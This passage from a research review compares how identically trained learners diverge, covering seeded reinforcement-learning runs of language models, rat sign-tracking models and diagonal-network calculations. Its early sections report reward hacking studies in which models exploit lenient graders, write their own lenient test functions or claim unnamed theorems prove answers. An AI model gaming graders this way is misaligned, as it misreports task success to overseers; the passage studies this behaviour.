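| Reward hacking | 7 | 90 to 100 | 1.7 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alive and honest" | 1 | 8.3 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues call a run collapsed if it passes fewer than 5 per cent of the visible tests, and hacking if its pass rates for the visible test and for all tests differ by more than 30 percentage points. They call any other run alive and honest. That label is generous for the one run that received it, which passed the visible test on five problems and solved none completely. It would be more accurate to say that seven runs learned to hack and three learned almost nothing useful.

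The seven hacking runs earned far more reward than the other three and behaved much like one another, so the ten runs don't divide into equally rewarded types. The results show that chance can decide whether a model finds a high-reward hack within a given amount of training. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

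Results from simpler agents can have the same ambiguity. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 runs of Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, on a simulated gene-therapy task. In one version, some runs formed a dense cluster with low rewards and the rest were spread broadly across higher rewards, but the average reward did not show this split. Here too, the runs differed mostly in how well the agents learned the task.

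In other experiments, every seed tested led to hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes five runs. In all five, the share of answers accepted by the grader rose, on average from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell, on average from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. But more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before reinforcement learning began, so the model did not have to discover the hack by luck. Five runs are also too few to rule out a substantial minority of exceptions. If a third of all runs did not lead to hacking, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that five runs all did.

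### Which hack a run adopts, and when

A grader with several flaws is a closer parallel to a choice between proxies. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model almost never wrote these answers, so they first taught it 14 of these patterns at different rates.

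The experiment used three seeds per judge on hard problems. Models exploited one judge in one of three runs and another in all three, and runs with the same judge could begin with different exploits. However, each seed also came with a different set of rates for the 14 patterns, so the models started with different habits and the runs cannot show how much variation chance alone would produce.

In six smaller runs, Lyu and colleagues taught the model only two patterns. They ran two seeds in each of three settings and kept the patterns' rates the same for both seeds. Both seeds started with the same exploit in every setting, but in one setting they ended with different ones. Both runs in that setting began by claiming that advanced algorithms had shown the answer to be correct. By step 300, one had switched to claiming that unnamed theorems proved the answer. The judge accepted this second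 claim more often (90 per cent of the time, against 61 for the first), but it had dropped out of the other run's answers before it could spread, so that run kept the first. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a run can replace the first proxy it adopts.

The seed can also affect how soon hacking becomes common. Deng and colleagues trained a model to write programs under eight training recipes, with ten seeded runs of each. The prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, so the model could write its own lenient version and still earn full reward. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

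One test of how much the onset varied repeatedly split the ten runs of a recipe in half and used the median onset of five runs to estimate that of the other five. The estimate was off by 24 per cent on average, with an error of about 9 per cent when the easy problems came first and 45 per cent when the problems most prone to hacking came last. For a recipe with a low learning rate the error was zero, presumably because none of its runs reached the threshold, so all were assigned the final step as their onset.

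These differences in timing make Jiang and colleagues' ten runs harder to interpret, because all ten stopped at step 120. If runs start hacking at different times, a fixed stopping point will divide them into those that have hacked and those that have not, even if every run would eventually hack. Meyer and colleagues watched their rats separate over five days and then remain distinct. To make a comparable claim about language models, researchers would need to continue the runs that had not yet hacked.

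### Similar scores, different behaviour

Hacking runs usually earn a different amount of reward from the rest. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) gives an example that better fits the comparison with sign-trackers and goal-trackers. Three copies of a system learned when to revise a plan and reached similar final accuracies of 46.7, 48.6 and 47.5 per cent. Each also averaged roughly two revisions per episode.

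The three copies timed their revisions quite differently. The first revised at the same two points in 99 per cent of episodes. The second's schedule had an entropy of 2.86 bits, which makes it as unpredictable as a choice among about seven equally likely schedules. The third usually made only the compulsory first commitment, so it must have made many more revisions in the remaining episodes. Three runs are too few to tell how many other patterns a larger batch would contain.

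Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found differences in how far a model relied on its own written reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation, reasoned in writing and then decided whether to speak or stay silent. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the experimenters removed its second half and counted how many decisions changed. They also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length and counted again. The dependence gap is

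gap = share of decisions changed by filler − share changed by removing half the reasoning

In the original model, filler changed 40.3 per cent of decisions and removing half the reasoning changed 27.7 per cent, a gap of 0.126. A positive gap means decisions changed less often with half of the real reasoning than with filler. Mendi and Bent then trained the model with two reward schemes, using three seeds for each.

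| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | -0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus for depending on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Under the first scheme, the effect changed sign between seeds. Each of the six gaps was statistically significant when the experimenters counted every tested decision as a separate observation. Someone who had trained only the second copy would have seemed to have solid evidence that this reward makes a model's reasoning matter less than filler. Testing that copy on more conversations would have made the conclusion look firmer without making it any more true of the reward scheme.

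### How much a few runs can show

Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test question, is the unit of evidence when comparing training methods. Similarly, 25 trials with one rat provide evidence about only one animal. By this standard, three runs per condition are very few. The bonus seems to have raised the average gap from about 0.03 to 0.08, but there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. A two-sided permutation test, which counts how many of those divisions would produce a difference at least as large, therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however large the effect.

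With four or five runs in each group, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.008. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports this value in two comparisons of reward-hacking models on tests of wider misbehaviour. It occurs only when every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other. A few runs can therefore show that two training methods differ if the difference is large compared with the variation between seeds.

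Two copies can prove that the seed matters if the experimenters test each one thoroughly, but describing how copies vary takes more runs. Ten copies cannot reliably distinguish two types from a continuum, and Zhao and colleagues used 80 or more when they looked for two peaks in the distribution. Among the reinforcement learning experiments here, only the maze agents come in batches that large with equal training reward and a choice between cues.

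Small effects also take many runs to detect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a student model would come to favour an animal without ever reading its name. A judge with a hidden preference for that animal scored the student's lists of invented syllables or numbers. They trained students in pairs from the same initial weights and prompts, giving each member of a pair a judge with a different favourite animal. They used between 8 and 28 pairs per condition, and every condition in which they established an effect had at least 16.

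Two of Kim and Choi's conditions had almost the same average result. With otters and beavers as the two animals, the student's preference shifted by an average of 0.026 on a logarithmic scale, and 15 of 16 pairs moved toward the judge's taste. With elephants and tigers, the average shift was 0.027, but only 10 of 20 pairs moved that way. Kim and Choi consider only the first result established.

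## Models of how similar learners come to differ

The experiments described so far do not establish how equally trained learners come to differ. In models of rats, each animal usually has a fixed characteristic that biases its behaviour towards the lever or the cup. For networks, a short calculation shows how a very small difference in starting weights can grow into a strong preference.

### Two learning systems in one rat

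*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) simulates each rat as a mixture of two learning systems. A planning system learns where each action leads and works out the quickest route to food. A feature system attaches a value to each object, such as the lever or the cup, and favours the most valuable one. A parameter between 0 and 1, ω (omega), sets how much weight the feature system gets.

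Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, set out the equations in full. When a rat acts on an object with value V, the feature system updates that value:

- δ = r + γV(next) − V
- new V = V + αδ

Here r is the reward just received (1 for a pellet, otherwise 0), and V(next) is the value of the best object the rat could turn to next. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the speed of learning. The reward prediction error, δ, is how much better events turned out than the old value implied.

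The lever is present only when food is on its way, but the cup is always there, so a rat that checks it between trials finds it empty. To represent these visits, the model multiplies the cup's value by (1 − u) after each trial, with a larger u when the wait before the next trial is longer. The cup therefore tends to end up with a lower value than the lever, although the food arrives in the cup.

The planning system gives action a in situation s the value

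Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the sum over next situations s′ of T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the learned estimate of the immediate reward, and T is the learned probability that the action leads to s′. Each extra step before the food multiplies the value by γ, which Cinotti and colleagues set at 0.8. A rat that goes straight to the cup approaches it, engages with it and eats, so the value of this route is 0.8² = 0.64. A rat that goes to the lever first needs one more step, so the value of that route is 0.8³ = 0.512. The model then subtracts the best available Q from each, leaving an "advantage" A of 0 for the cup and −0.128 for the lever.

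Finally, the model combines the two systems and turns the result into a choice:

- P(a) = (1 − ω)A(a) + ωV(object of a)
- the probability of choosing a is proportional to e^(P(a)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choices are. Suppose the lever's value has reached 0.6 and the cup's 0.2, with τ at 0.15. A rat with ω = 0.05 will choose the lever on about 34 per cent of the trials on which it goes to either object, and a rat with ω = 0.8 on about 88 per cent. The lever and cup are equally attractive when ω is about 0.24. Rats near that value behave like intermediates, so the model produces a continuum of behaviour unless the distribution of ω has two peaks.

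Lesaint and colleagues got the closest match to real rats by letting several parameters differ between groups, but varying ω alone also reproduced the main pattern. The model works only because the two systems favour different actions. When the team replaced the feature system with a standard trial-and-error system, which values whole situations instead of objects, every simulated rat goal-tracked whatever its weighting, because both systems had learned the shortest route to food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* makes the same argument about pigeons, some of which keep pecking a light even when pecking cancels their food.

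Several other pairs of systems could reproduce the approach behaviour, so behaviour alone does not single out this model. A drug experiment on rats bred for sign-tracking or goal-tracking provides stronger support. Before each of seven sessions, the rats received flupentixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and neither group showed its usual response. In an eighth session without the drug, the goal-trackers behaved almost like untreated goal-trackers, while the sign-trackers behaved as untreated sign-trackers had on their first day. The model can reproduce this result if dopamine carries the reward prediction error, because the feature system needs that signal to learn and the planning system does not. The model does not explain why rats differ in ω.

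### A prediction about the wait between trials

The model predicted that shortening the wait between trials would increase goal-tracking, because rats would have less time to find the cup empty and the cup would keep more of its value. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*. Over ten daily sessions, 7 rats waited an average of 60 seconds between trials and 12 rats waited an average of 120 seconds.

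The rats with the longer wait favoured the lever, with a mean approach index above 0.17. Those with the shorter wait had a mean of −0.11, which was not reliably below zero, but the difference between the groups was significant. The long-wait rats also spent more time in the cup between trials, an average of 15.1 seconds against 6.8, as the explanation requires. However, the main comparison treats each session as a separate observation, which overstates the amount of independent evidence from the 19 rats.

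Earlier experiments had already found weaker sign-tracking with short waits, so the prediction was also less risky than it might seem. Cinotti and colleagues point out that the effect depends only on the feature system. A successful test therefore supports the idea that unrewarded visits lower the cup's value, but provides little evidence that rats also have a planning system.

Cinotti and colleagues simulated 20 rats with different values of ω and put each one through both conditions. The simulated rats mostly chose the lever after long waits and the cup after short ones. The researchers also had to revise the model to match dopamine recordings. In the original version, eating the pellet changed the value of the food, so a rat that always went to the lever first learned nothing about the cup. In the revised version, eating the pellet changes the value of the cup instead. This version correctly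 produces a larger dopamine response to food after long waits, when the cup's value has fallen further.

In the simulations, a short enough wait can make every rat goal-track, including "latent" sign-trackers whose feature system dominates. Lengthening the wait cannot make every rat sign-track, because it hardly affects rats that rely on planning. The proportion of goal-trackers in an experiment may therefore depend on the length of the wait as well as on differences between the rats.

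Two of Lee and colleagues' findings fit the model less well. The short-wait rats started as goal-trackers, with a mean index of −0.38 over the first five days, but averaged +0.15 over the last five. Cinotti and colleagues can account for this drift because the lever's value keeps rising slowly in the model. The short-wait rats also tended to visit the cup for about two seconds and then turn to the lever. With extra steps added to each trial, the original model produced the opposite order. Cinotti and colleagues suggest that the rats went to the lever because its value was still uncertain, but they added this explanation after seeing the result.

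### One learning process and two kinds of salience

Honey and colleagues explain the same differences without a second learning system. In their model, HeiDI, a rat has two sensitivities, α for how salient it finds the cue and β for how salient it finds the reward. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate above.) Training builds one association from cue to reward, V(CR), and another from reward to cue, V(RC). With a single cue, the changes on each trial are

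- change in V(CR) = α(β − V(CR))
- change in V(RC) = β(α − V(RC))

When the cue appears, the two associations combine into a total strength, which the model divides between responses to the cue and responses to the reward:

- total = V(CR) + V(CR) × V(RC)
- cue response = total × α / (α + V(CR))
- reward response = total × V(CR) / (α + V(CR))

After long training, V(CR) reaches β and V(RC) reaches α, so the cue response and the reward response end up in the ratio α to β. A rat with α = 0.7 and β = 0.5 has a cue response of about 0.50 and a reward response of about 0.35. For a rat with α = 0.3 and the same β, the values are about 0.24 and 0.41. The association from cue to reward is equally strong in both rats, but the first mainly sign-tracks and the second mainly goal-tracks.

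The models differ on whether a rat's tendency to sign-track should carry over from one food to another. If ω belongs to the rat, an animal that sign-tracks for pellets should tend to sign-track for sucrose too. HeiDI allows β to differ between foods, which fits Patitucci and colleagues' finding that rats' preferences for the two rewards were unrelated. The drug experiment supports two systems, since a single learning process does not readily explain why blocking dopamine prevented one response from developing and only masked the other. However, Cinotti and colleagues discuss an experiment in which learning to goal-track to a sound blocked rats' later sign-tracking to a lever. The experimenters concluded that both responses depend on a shared prediction error, but Cinotti and colleagues reply that the animals may all have been latent sign-trackers.

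HeiDI does not readily explain the order in which the responses appear. Early in training V(CR) is close to zero, so the model predicts that rats will direct nearly all of their response to the cue, but most of the Michigan rats began at the cup. The equations leave out the rats' earlier meals there. Honey and colleagues assume that a cue becomes less salient while it lasts, so they expect rats to favour the lever early in a trial and the cup later. Their data show this pattern, but Lee and colleagues' short-wait rats did the reverse. Honey and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about the salience of the cue and do not know why rats differ in either sensitivity.

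### Two ways of learning in people

Experimenters have looked for the same division in 129 healthy men. Each man lay in a brain scanner and saw one of five patterns, paired with a tone, on one side of a screen. Each pattern reliably predicted a particular win or loss of up to two euros, and a picture of the money then appeared on the other side. The experimenters measured how strongly a pattern's value drew the man's gaze towards it and away from the place where the money would appear. They called the top third of the men sign-trackers and the bottom third goal-trackers, with 43 in each group.

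In the sign-trackers, activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, followed the reward prediction error. The experimenters could not detect this signal in the goal-trackers. Both groups showed activity related to a second error, surprise at which picture appeared regardless of its value. In one part of the parietal cortex, this activity was stronger in the goal-trackers. A planning system needs this second error to learn which events follow which. The two groups chose the better of two patterns about equally often, 95 and 98 per cent of the time, so they had apparently learned the values equally well.

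These results support the idea of two learning systems, but they do not show that people come in two types. The gaze scores were spread broadly around zero, and the two groups are the ends of that spread. In a fitted model with a weighting parameter, the goal-trackers' gaze depended mostly on uncertainty about what would follow (average weight 0.84). The sign-trackers' gaze depended about equally on uncertainty and value (0.48), so they were closer to intermediates than to a pure type.

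### How a tiny head start becomes a preference

Nobody sets a parameter like ω when retraining a network, but the starting weights can have a similar effect. The following calculation illustrates this with a model much simpler than any network in the experiments.

Two cues, A and B, always appear together, and the correct output is always 1. The network's output is a + b, where a and b are the effective weights on the two cues. Its error is r = 1 − a − b, and its loss is ½r². The loss is zero whenever a + b = 1, so the data don't determine how the total is divided between a and b. Suppose the seed starts a at 0.001 and b at 0.001728. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in proportion to how much the adjustment reduces the loss. If the steps are very small, the final split depends on how the effective weights are built from the parameters.

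When the weights are the parameters, da/dt = r and db/dt = r. Both weights grow at the same rate, so the difference b − a stays at 0.000728. When they add up to 1, each is almost exactly 0.50.

**Each weight is a square.** If a = u² and b = v², then du/dt = 2ur and dv/dt = 2vr. Because u and v grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio b/a stays at 1.728. The final weights are a = 1/2.728 ≈ 0.37 and b = 1.728/2.728 ≈ 0.63.

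**Each weight is a cube.** Let a = u³ and b = v³, with u starting at 0.1 and v at 0.12. Then du/dt = 3u²r, so the larger parameter grows faster in percentage terms. Dividing by u² shows that 1/u falls at the rate 3r. Since 1/v falls at the same rate, 1/u − 1/v stays at 10 − 8.33 ≈ 1.67. The only positive solution that also satisfies u³ + v³ = 1 has u ≈ 0.37 and v ≈ 0.98, so the final weights are about 0.05 and 0.95.

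| Effective weight | What stays constant | Final weight on A | Final weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter itself | b − a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square of a parameter | b/a | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Cube of a parameter | 1/u − 1/v | 0.05 | 0.95 |

All three networks end with no error. If a different seed swapped the starting values, the final weights would swap too, and in a batch of cubic networks, some would rely almost wholly on A and others almost wholly on B. This is one way to get two peaks like those in the question task, although the networks in that task were far more complicated.

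Each power represents the depth of the network, so a cube means that a cue's signal passes through three equal weights in a row, one in each layer. In a diagonal linear network, every cue has its own chain of weights. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) describes the version in which each effective weight is a parameter raised to the power of the depth.

The size of the starting weights matters as well as their ratio. If both effective weights start a thousand times smaller, the cubic network ends at about 0.0002 and 0.9998, while the squared network still ends at 0.37 and 0.63. If the cubic network starts at 0.125 and 0.216, in the same ratio, it ends at only 0.32 and 0.68. More generally, *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) explains that deeper diagonal networks can start from larger weights than two-layer ones and still reach solutions that use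 few cues.

Depth also makes the choice harder to reverse. Suppose the network is then trained further on examples in which A appears alone and the correct output is still 1. The weight on A initially grows at 1 times the error in the simplest network, 1.47 times the error in the squared one and 0.17 times the error in the cubic one. Growth is slow in the cubic network because it has almost no weight on A, and a parameter close to zero changes slowly.

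Depth has this effect only if each cue keeps its own chain. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports that when a two-layer linear network has every unit connected to every unit in the next layer and starts with tiny weights, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For these two cues, that solution gives each a weight of 0.50, whatever the seed. Real networks are nonlinear and fit neither case, so the calculation shows that seeds can produce near-categorical preferences but not how often they do.

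### When the seed stops mattering

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extend this kind of analysis to many cues and unequal chains of weights. They describe training as a race. Each cue's weight has to cover a "distance", fixed by its starting parameters, at a "speed" fixed by the cue's correlation with the remaining error. For a three-layer network with starting scale s, the time it takes a cue to become important is

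time = distance / (speed × s)

The cue with the shortest time grows first, and the network then fits the data as well as it can with that cue before another starts to grow. In the cubic example, the distances are 1/0.1 = 10 for A and 1/0.12 ≈ 8.3 for B, and the difference between them stayed constant.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with four cues and two training cases. When all four cues are penalized equally, the solution with the smallest total weight relies on the third and fourth. Halving the penalty on the first cue, as a shorter distance would, shifts the solution to the first and fourth. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. The proofs assume starting weights approaching zero and infinitely small training steps, neither of which holds in practice. In their simulation, Zhao and colleagues started the parameters at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰.

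The race also shows when every seed should lead to the same proxy. Researchers call a cue more available if a network can extract it more easily, whether or not it predicts the answer better. If cue B in the cubic example is k times as strong as cue A, it is also k times as fast. Suppose each seed draws both starting parameters at random from within 20 per cent of some tiny value. B will grow first if k times its starting parameter exceeds A's, which gives the following results.

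| Strength of B relative to A | Runs in which B grows first (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 71 |
| 1.2 | 85 |
| 1.5 | 100 |

The seed alone determines the outcome when the strengths are equal, but has no effect when one has a 50 per cent advantage. The advantage needed to override the seed depends on the network. In the two-layer diagonal networks that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the distance stops depending on the seed as the starting weights approach zero, so even a slight advantage in strength would determine the outcome. With three or more layers, the distance still depends on the seed.

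Experiments on real networks show both patterns. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks favoured some cues, such as colour, over others that predicted the answer equally well. McCoy and colleagues describe some network designs that learned the same rule from every seed and others that learned different rules from different seeds. Simplicity bias, a network's tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, can make seeds agree early in training even if they later differ. In Qin and colleagues' question task, the networks began with the linear rule and only some later moved away from it.

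The calculation covers only part of this, because availability enters it as the strength of a signal. Counting brackets is a different computation from checking that they nest, and the difference in difficulty can't be expressed as a single number for strength. Availability also depends on the rest of the training data, as the effect of the textured backgrounds in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first mazes suggests.

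Similarly, using a tone instead of a lever as the cue can hide differences between rats. In Cinotti and colleagues' model, shortening the wait between trials can also hide them.

### How early choices shape later experience

In the calculation, both cues were present whatever the network did, but an animal or a reinforcement learning agent learns mostly about the things it tries. A chance preference can therefore lead to experience that strengthens that preference.

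Early chance choices matter most when a learner changes quickly and explores little. Suppose a learner chooses between two objects that each always pay a reward of 1. Both values start at zero, and only the chosen object's value changes. With the temperature of 0.15 from the rat simulations and a learning rate of 0.5, the first choice raises one value to 0.5, and the learner then repeats that choice with a probability of about 97 per cent. With the slower learning rate of 0.03, the probability is only 55 per cent.

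Such a preference need not be permanent. Once the favoured object's value reaches 1, a learner that has never tried the other object will try it about once in 790 choices. Each try raises that object's value a little, until the learner is indifferent again. An observer may therefore mistake a temporary preference for a lasting type if training ends too early.

Cinotti and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulated rats. When the feature system controlled behaviour and favoured the lever, the rat seldom went straight to the cup. Its planning system then had few opportunities to learn where that route led, so it gave the cup a smaller advantage than it would have with more practice. The weighting parameter was meant only to divide control between the two systems, but it also changed what the planning system learned.

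Experiments on real mice provide stronger evidence. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel left or right depending on which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. On trials with no pattern, the mouse received water half the time whatever it did. The task stayed the same from the first day, and 30 of the mice reached at least 70 per cent correct, after a median of 19 days.

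Because a pattern never appeared on both sides, a mouse could solve the task by watching only one of them. Some mice learned to turn left for a pattern on the left and right otherwise. Others did the reverse, and still others used both patterns. All three strategies reached similar accuracy, and the mice were spread along a continuum between them. Trials without a pattern worked like a conflict test, because a mouse that relied only on the left pattern turned right for an empty screen, as it did for a pattern on the right.

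A mouse's early behaviour predicted the strategy it used weeks later. Before they attended to the patterns, most mice had begun to favour one direction, and those that favoured left later relied more on the left pattern. Liebana and colleagues compared several models of this early bias. The model that best explained it combined an initial leaning, perhaps a preferred paw, with chance differences in how often each direction was rewarded. Luck in the first few days may have influenced which cue a mouse used weeks later, but the experimenters did not assign the early rewards, so they did not separate the effect of luck from that of the initial leaning.

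The team reproduced these paths with a deep network that learns from reward. According to *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, a commentary on the work, saddle points governed the network's changes of strategy. These are settings of the weights at which learning almost stops although better settings exist nearby. Training can stall there before moving off in a direction set by small earlier differences. The diagonal networks in Zhao and colleagues' analysis also move from one saddle point to the next, adding a cue each time.

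### A lasting parameter and a starting point

The rat models attribute the differences to a stable property of each animal, while the network calculation attributes them to the seed. A simulated rat keeps the same ω throughout its training, and HeiDI fixes how salient a rat finds a given cue and reward. If someone erased everything a strong sign-tracker had learned and trained it again, either model predicts that it would become a sign-tracker again. A seed sets only a network's starting weights and the chance events during training. Erasing what a network has learned means drawing new starting weights, so the network may come to rely on the other cue when it is retrained.

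Experiments that train rats with two levers partly test whether a rat's preference starts by chance or reflects a lasting characteristic. If each preference started by chance, a rat's behaviour on one lever should be only weakly correlated with its behaviour on the other. Iliescu and colleagues found a strong correlation when both levers led to the same reward, which is evidence for a lasting characteristic. But the rats learned about both levers during the same sessions and ate from the same cup, so a habit that started by chance on one lever could have spread to the other. Training the rats on the second lever months later, in a different chamber, would be a better test.

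The contrast is less sharp in the calculation itself, because 1/u − 1/v keeps its initial value for as long as the two cues stay together. This constant preserves a difference set by the seed, but only between these two cues, so it would not make the network favour a similar cue in another task. A rat's ω is supposed to apply to any cue the rat can approach.

The models also differ in what the learner knows about the option it neglects. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn that the lever predicts food, and in Lesaint and colleagues' model both systems keep learning regardless of which one dominates. Changing ω would therefore change a trained rat's behaviour without further training. This fits the effect of the drug that Campus and colleagues gave to rats with established preferences.

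The cubic network has no second system to use instead. Its weight on cue A is close to zero, and only new training can raise it. If the designer intended the network to use A, it has reached a perfect score while learning almost nothing about that cue. Larger networks may contain information about cues they do not act on, so failing a conflict test does not prove that a network lacks the intended goal. But if a proxy always agrees with that goal in training, the reward does not require the network to represent the goal.

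Some animals may be in a similar position. In Liebana and colleagues' one-sided mice, dopamine in one part of the striatum came to respond to the pattern a mouse relied on but not to the other, even when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. These mice had earned water for correct turns on both sides for weeks, but Liebana and colleagues suggest that the mice may have had no neural representation of the neglected pattern for dopamine to train.

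## Predicting which proxy a training run will adopt

A forecast can cover a training recipe or a single run. The recipe is everything the experimenter chooses, such as the network's design, data, reward and learning rate. A recipe-level forecast gives the share of runs that will adopt each proxy, for example that 30 per cent of seeds will lead to the linear rule for forming questions. A run-level forecast gives the proxy that one run will adopt.

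An accurate forecast of how often a training recipe produces each proxy can be of little use for predicting a single run. Someone who knows only that 30 per cent of runs adopt the linear rule should predict the hierarchical rule every time, and will be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Similarly, a buyer who knows which supplier a shipment of rats came from can guess whether most will approach the lever or the food cup, but will still know little about any one animal. Such forecasts help a researcher choose between two recipes, but a developer about to release one trained model needs to know which rule that model learned.

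### Counting outcomes over repeated runs

The most direct way to estimate what share of runs will adopt each proxy is to train many copies, give each a conflict test and count the results. This count can't be recovered from papers that report only the average or best run, a practice that Govoni and colleagues criticise.

A moderate number of runs is enough to estimate how often a common proxy appears. If a proxy appears in a share p of all runs, an estimate of p from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.3 and n = 100, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 21 and 39 per cent.

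Rare proxies are much harder to find, because the chance that n runs all miss one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True frequency | Chance that 100 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 13% | about 150 |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 98% | about 15,000 |

A proxy that appears in none of 100 runs could therefore still have a true frequency of up to about 3 per cent, since at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. The experimenters found the 1-in-500 maze agents only because they had trained 512 copies with the same recipe. Even 1,500 runs would produce only three such agents on average, too few to estimate their frequency precisely.

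The maze agents took 40 minutes each to train, so 1,500 of them would need about 1,000 hours on one graphics processor. Deng and colleagues report 49 hours per run for a fairly small language model, so 1,500 runs would need 73,500 hours, or more than eight years. Training one of the largest models occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, so developers can rarely repeat it even once. They can repeat a short final stage of training from the same starting weights, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT, but the copies will share whatever the earlier training happened to produce.

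### Frequencies from smaller networks

Training many small networks takes less compute, but Li and colleagues' bracket experiment gives reason to doubt that a large network will adopt each proxy as often as small ones do. They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, under 18 recipes with 15 seeds each. The recipes combined one, two or three layers with two widths and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Every network labelled at least 99 per cent of ordinary strings correctly.

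The table shows how many of the 90 networks at each depth followed the counting rule on every conflict string, and how many followed the nesting rule on at least 90 per cent of those strings.

| Layers | Counting on every conflict string | Nesting on at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

One-layer networks never learned to nest but some deeper ones did, so studying only one-layer networks would have led to the wrong prediction for deeper ones. Counting became rarer with a second layer and more common again with a third, so extrapolating from the first two depths could also have given the wrong answer. Weight decay made counting more likely in networks with one or three layers and nesting more likely in those with two. Width made no detectable difference.

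These networks have only 53,000 to 153,000 weights, and going from one layer to two may matter more than going from 60 to 80. But depth also mattered in Zhao and colleagues' version of the question task, where three-layer networks applied neither rule consistently and six-layer networks split between the two. Without a theory of why the frequencies change with size, counts from small networks are weak evidence about large ones.

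### A third rule that nobody had planned

Li and colleagues designed their conflict test to separate counting from nesting. When they compared the networks' answers string by string, they found a third group of eighteen networks whose nearly identical answers fitted neither rule. These networks answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one.

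These networks consistently followed a simple rule, but they scored about 55 per cent for nesting because about 55 per cent of the conflict strings happened to begin with a closing bracket. On that score alone, they would have seemed undecided between the two rules, like a rat with an approach index near zero.

The first-symbol rule is only about 75 per cent accurate on the training data, because it gets every "true" string right but only half of the "false" ones. These networks scored at least 99 per cent, so they must have used something better on ordinary strings and fallen back on the first symbol only when a string was unfamiliar. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is a remnant of early training, which the network later learned to suppress on ordinary strings but not on others. In support of this, other researchers have found that weight decay removes such remnants. All 18 networks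 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and every one-layer network trained with it learned to count.

Researchers usually infer from a conflict test which cue a network relied on when the cues agreed, but that inference would be wrong for these 18 networks.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule without showing it any conflict strings. They examined its attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head gives the symbols it has read weights that add up to 1, and takes more information from the symbols with larger weights. The networks answered at a marker after the last bracket, so the team recorded each head's weights there.

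A network that checks nesting, unlike one that only counts, needs to detect the positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, which Li and colleagues called violations. In the string `()))`, for example, the third and fourth symbols are violations because they bring the number of closing brackets to two and then three, with only one opening bracket. This is an ordinary training string because it breaks both the counting rule and the nesting rule.

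Suppose a head gives the four symbols weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with the larger weights on the violations. A threshold of 0.3 then separates the violations from the other positions exactly. It would work equally well if the larger weights were on the other positions. The team called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in this way, in either direction, on at least 80 per cent of the ordinary strings that contained both.

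No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head labelled most conflict strings according to the rule. The absence of a head was a less reliable sign that a network would not follow the rule, because 32 per cent of the networks that followed it had no such head.

The team repeated the exercise with 79 transformers trained to turn statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters. They differed essentially only in their seeds, which makes them a better counterpart to a group of rats. The indicator this time was an attention head that placed more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary verb just before the network generated the question. Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had such a head.

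Of those 59, 76 per cent mostly followed the hierarchical rule on conflict sentences, and 85 per cent of all networks that followed it had the head. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule. Always guessing "hierarchical" would therefore have been right for 67 per cent of the 79, and guessing from whether a network had the head would have been right for about 72 per cent. In this batch, checking for the head was only slightly better than relying on the recipe's usual outcome.

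### How well the predictions hold for new networks

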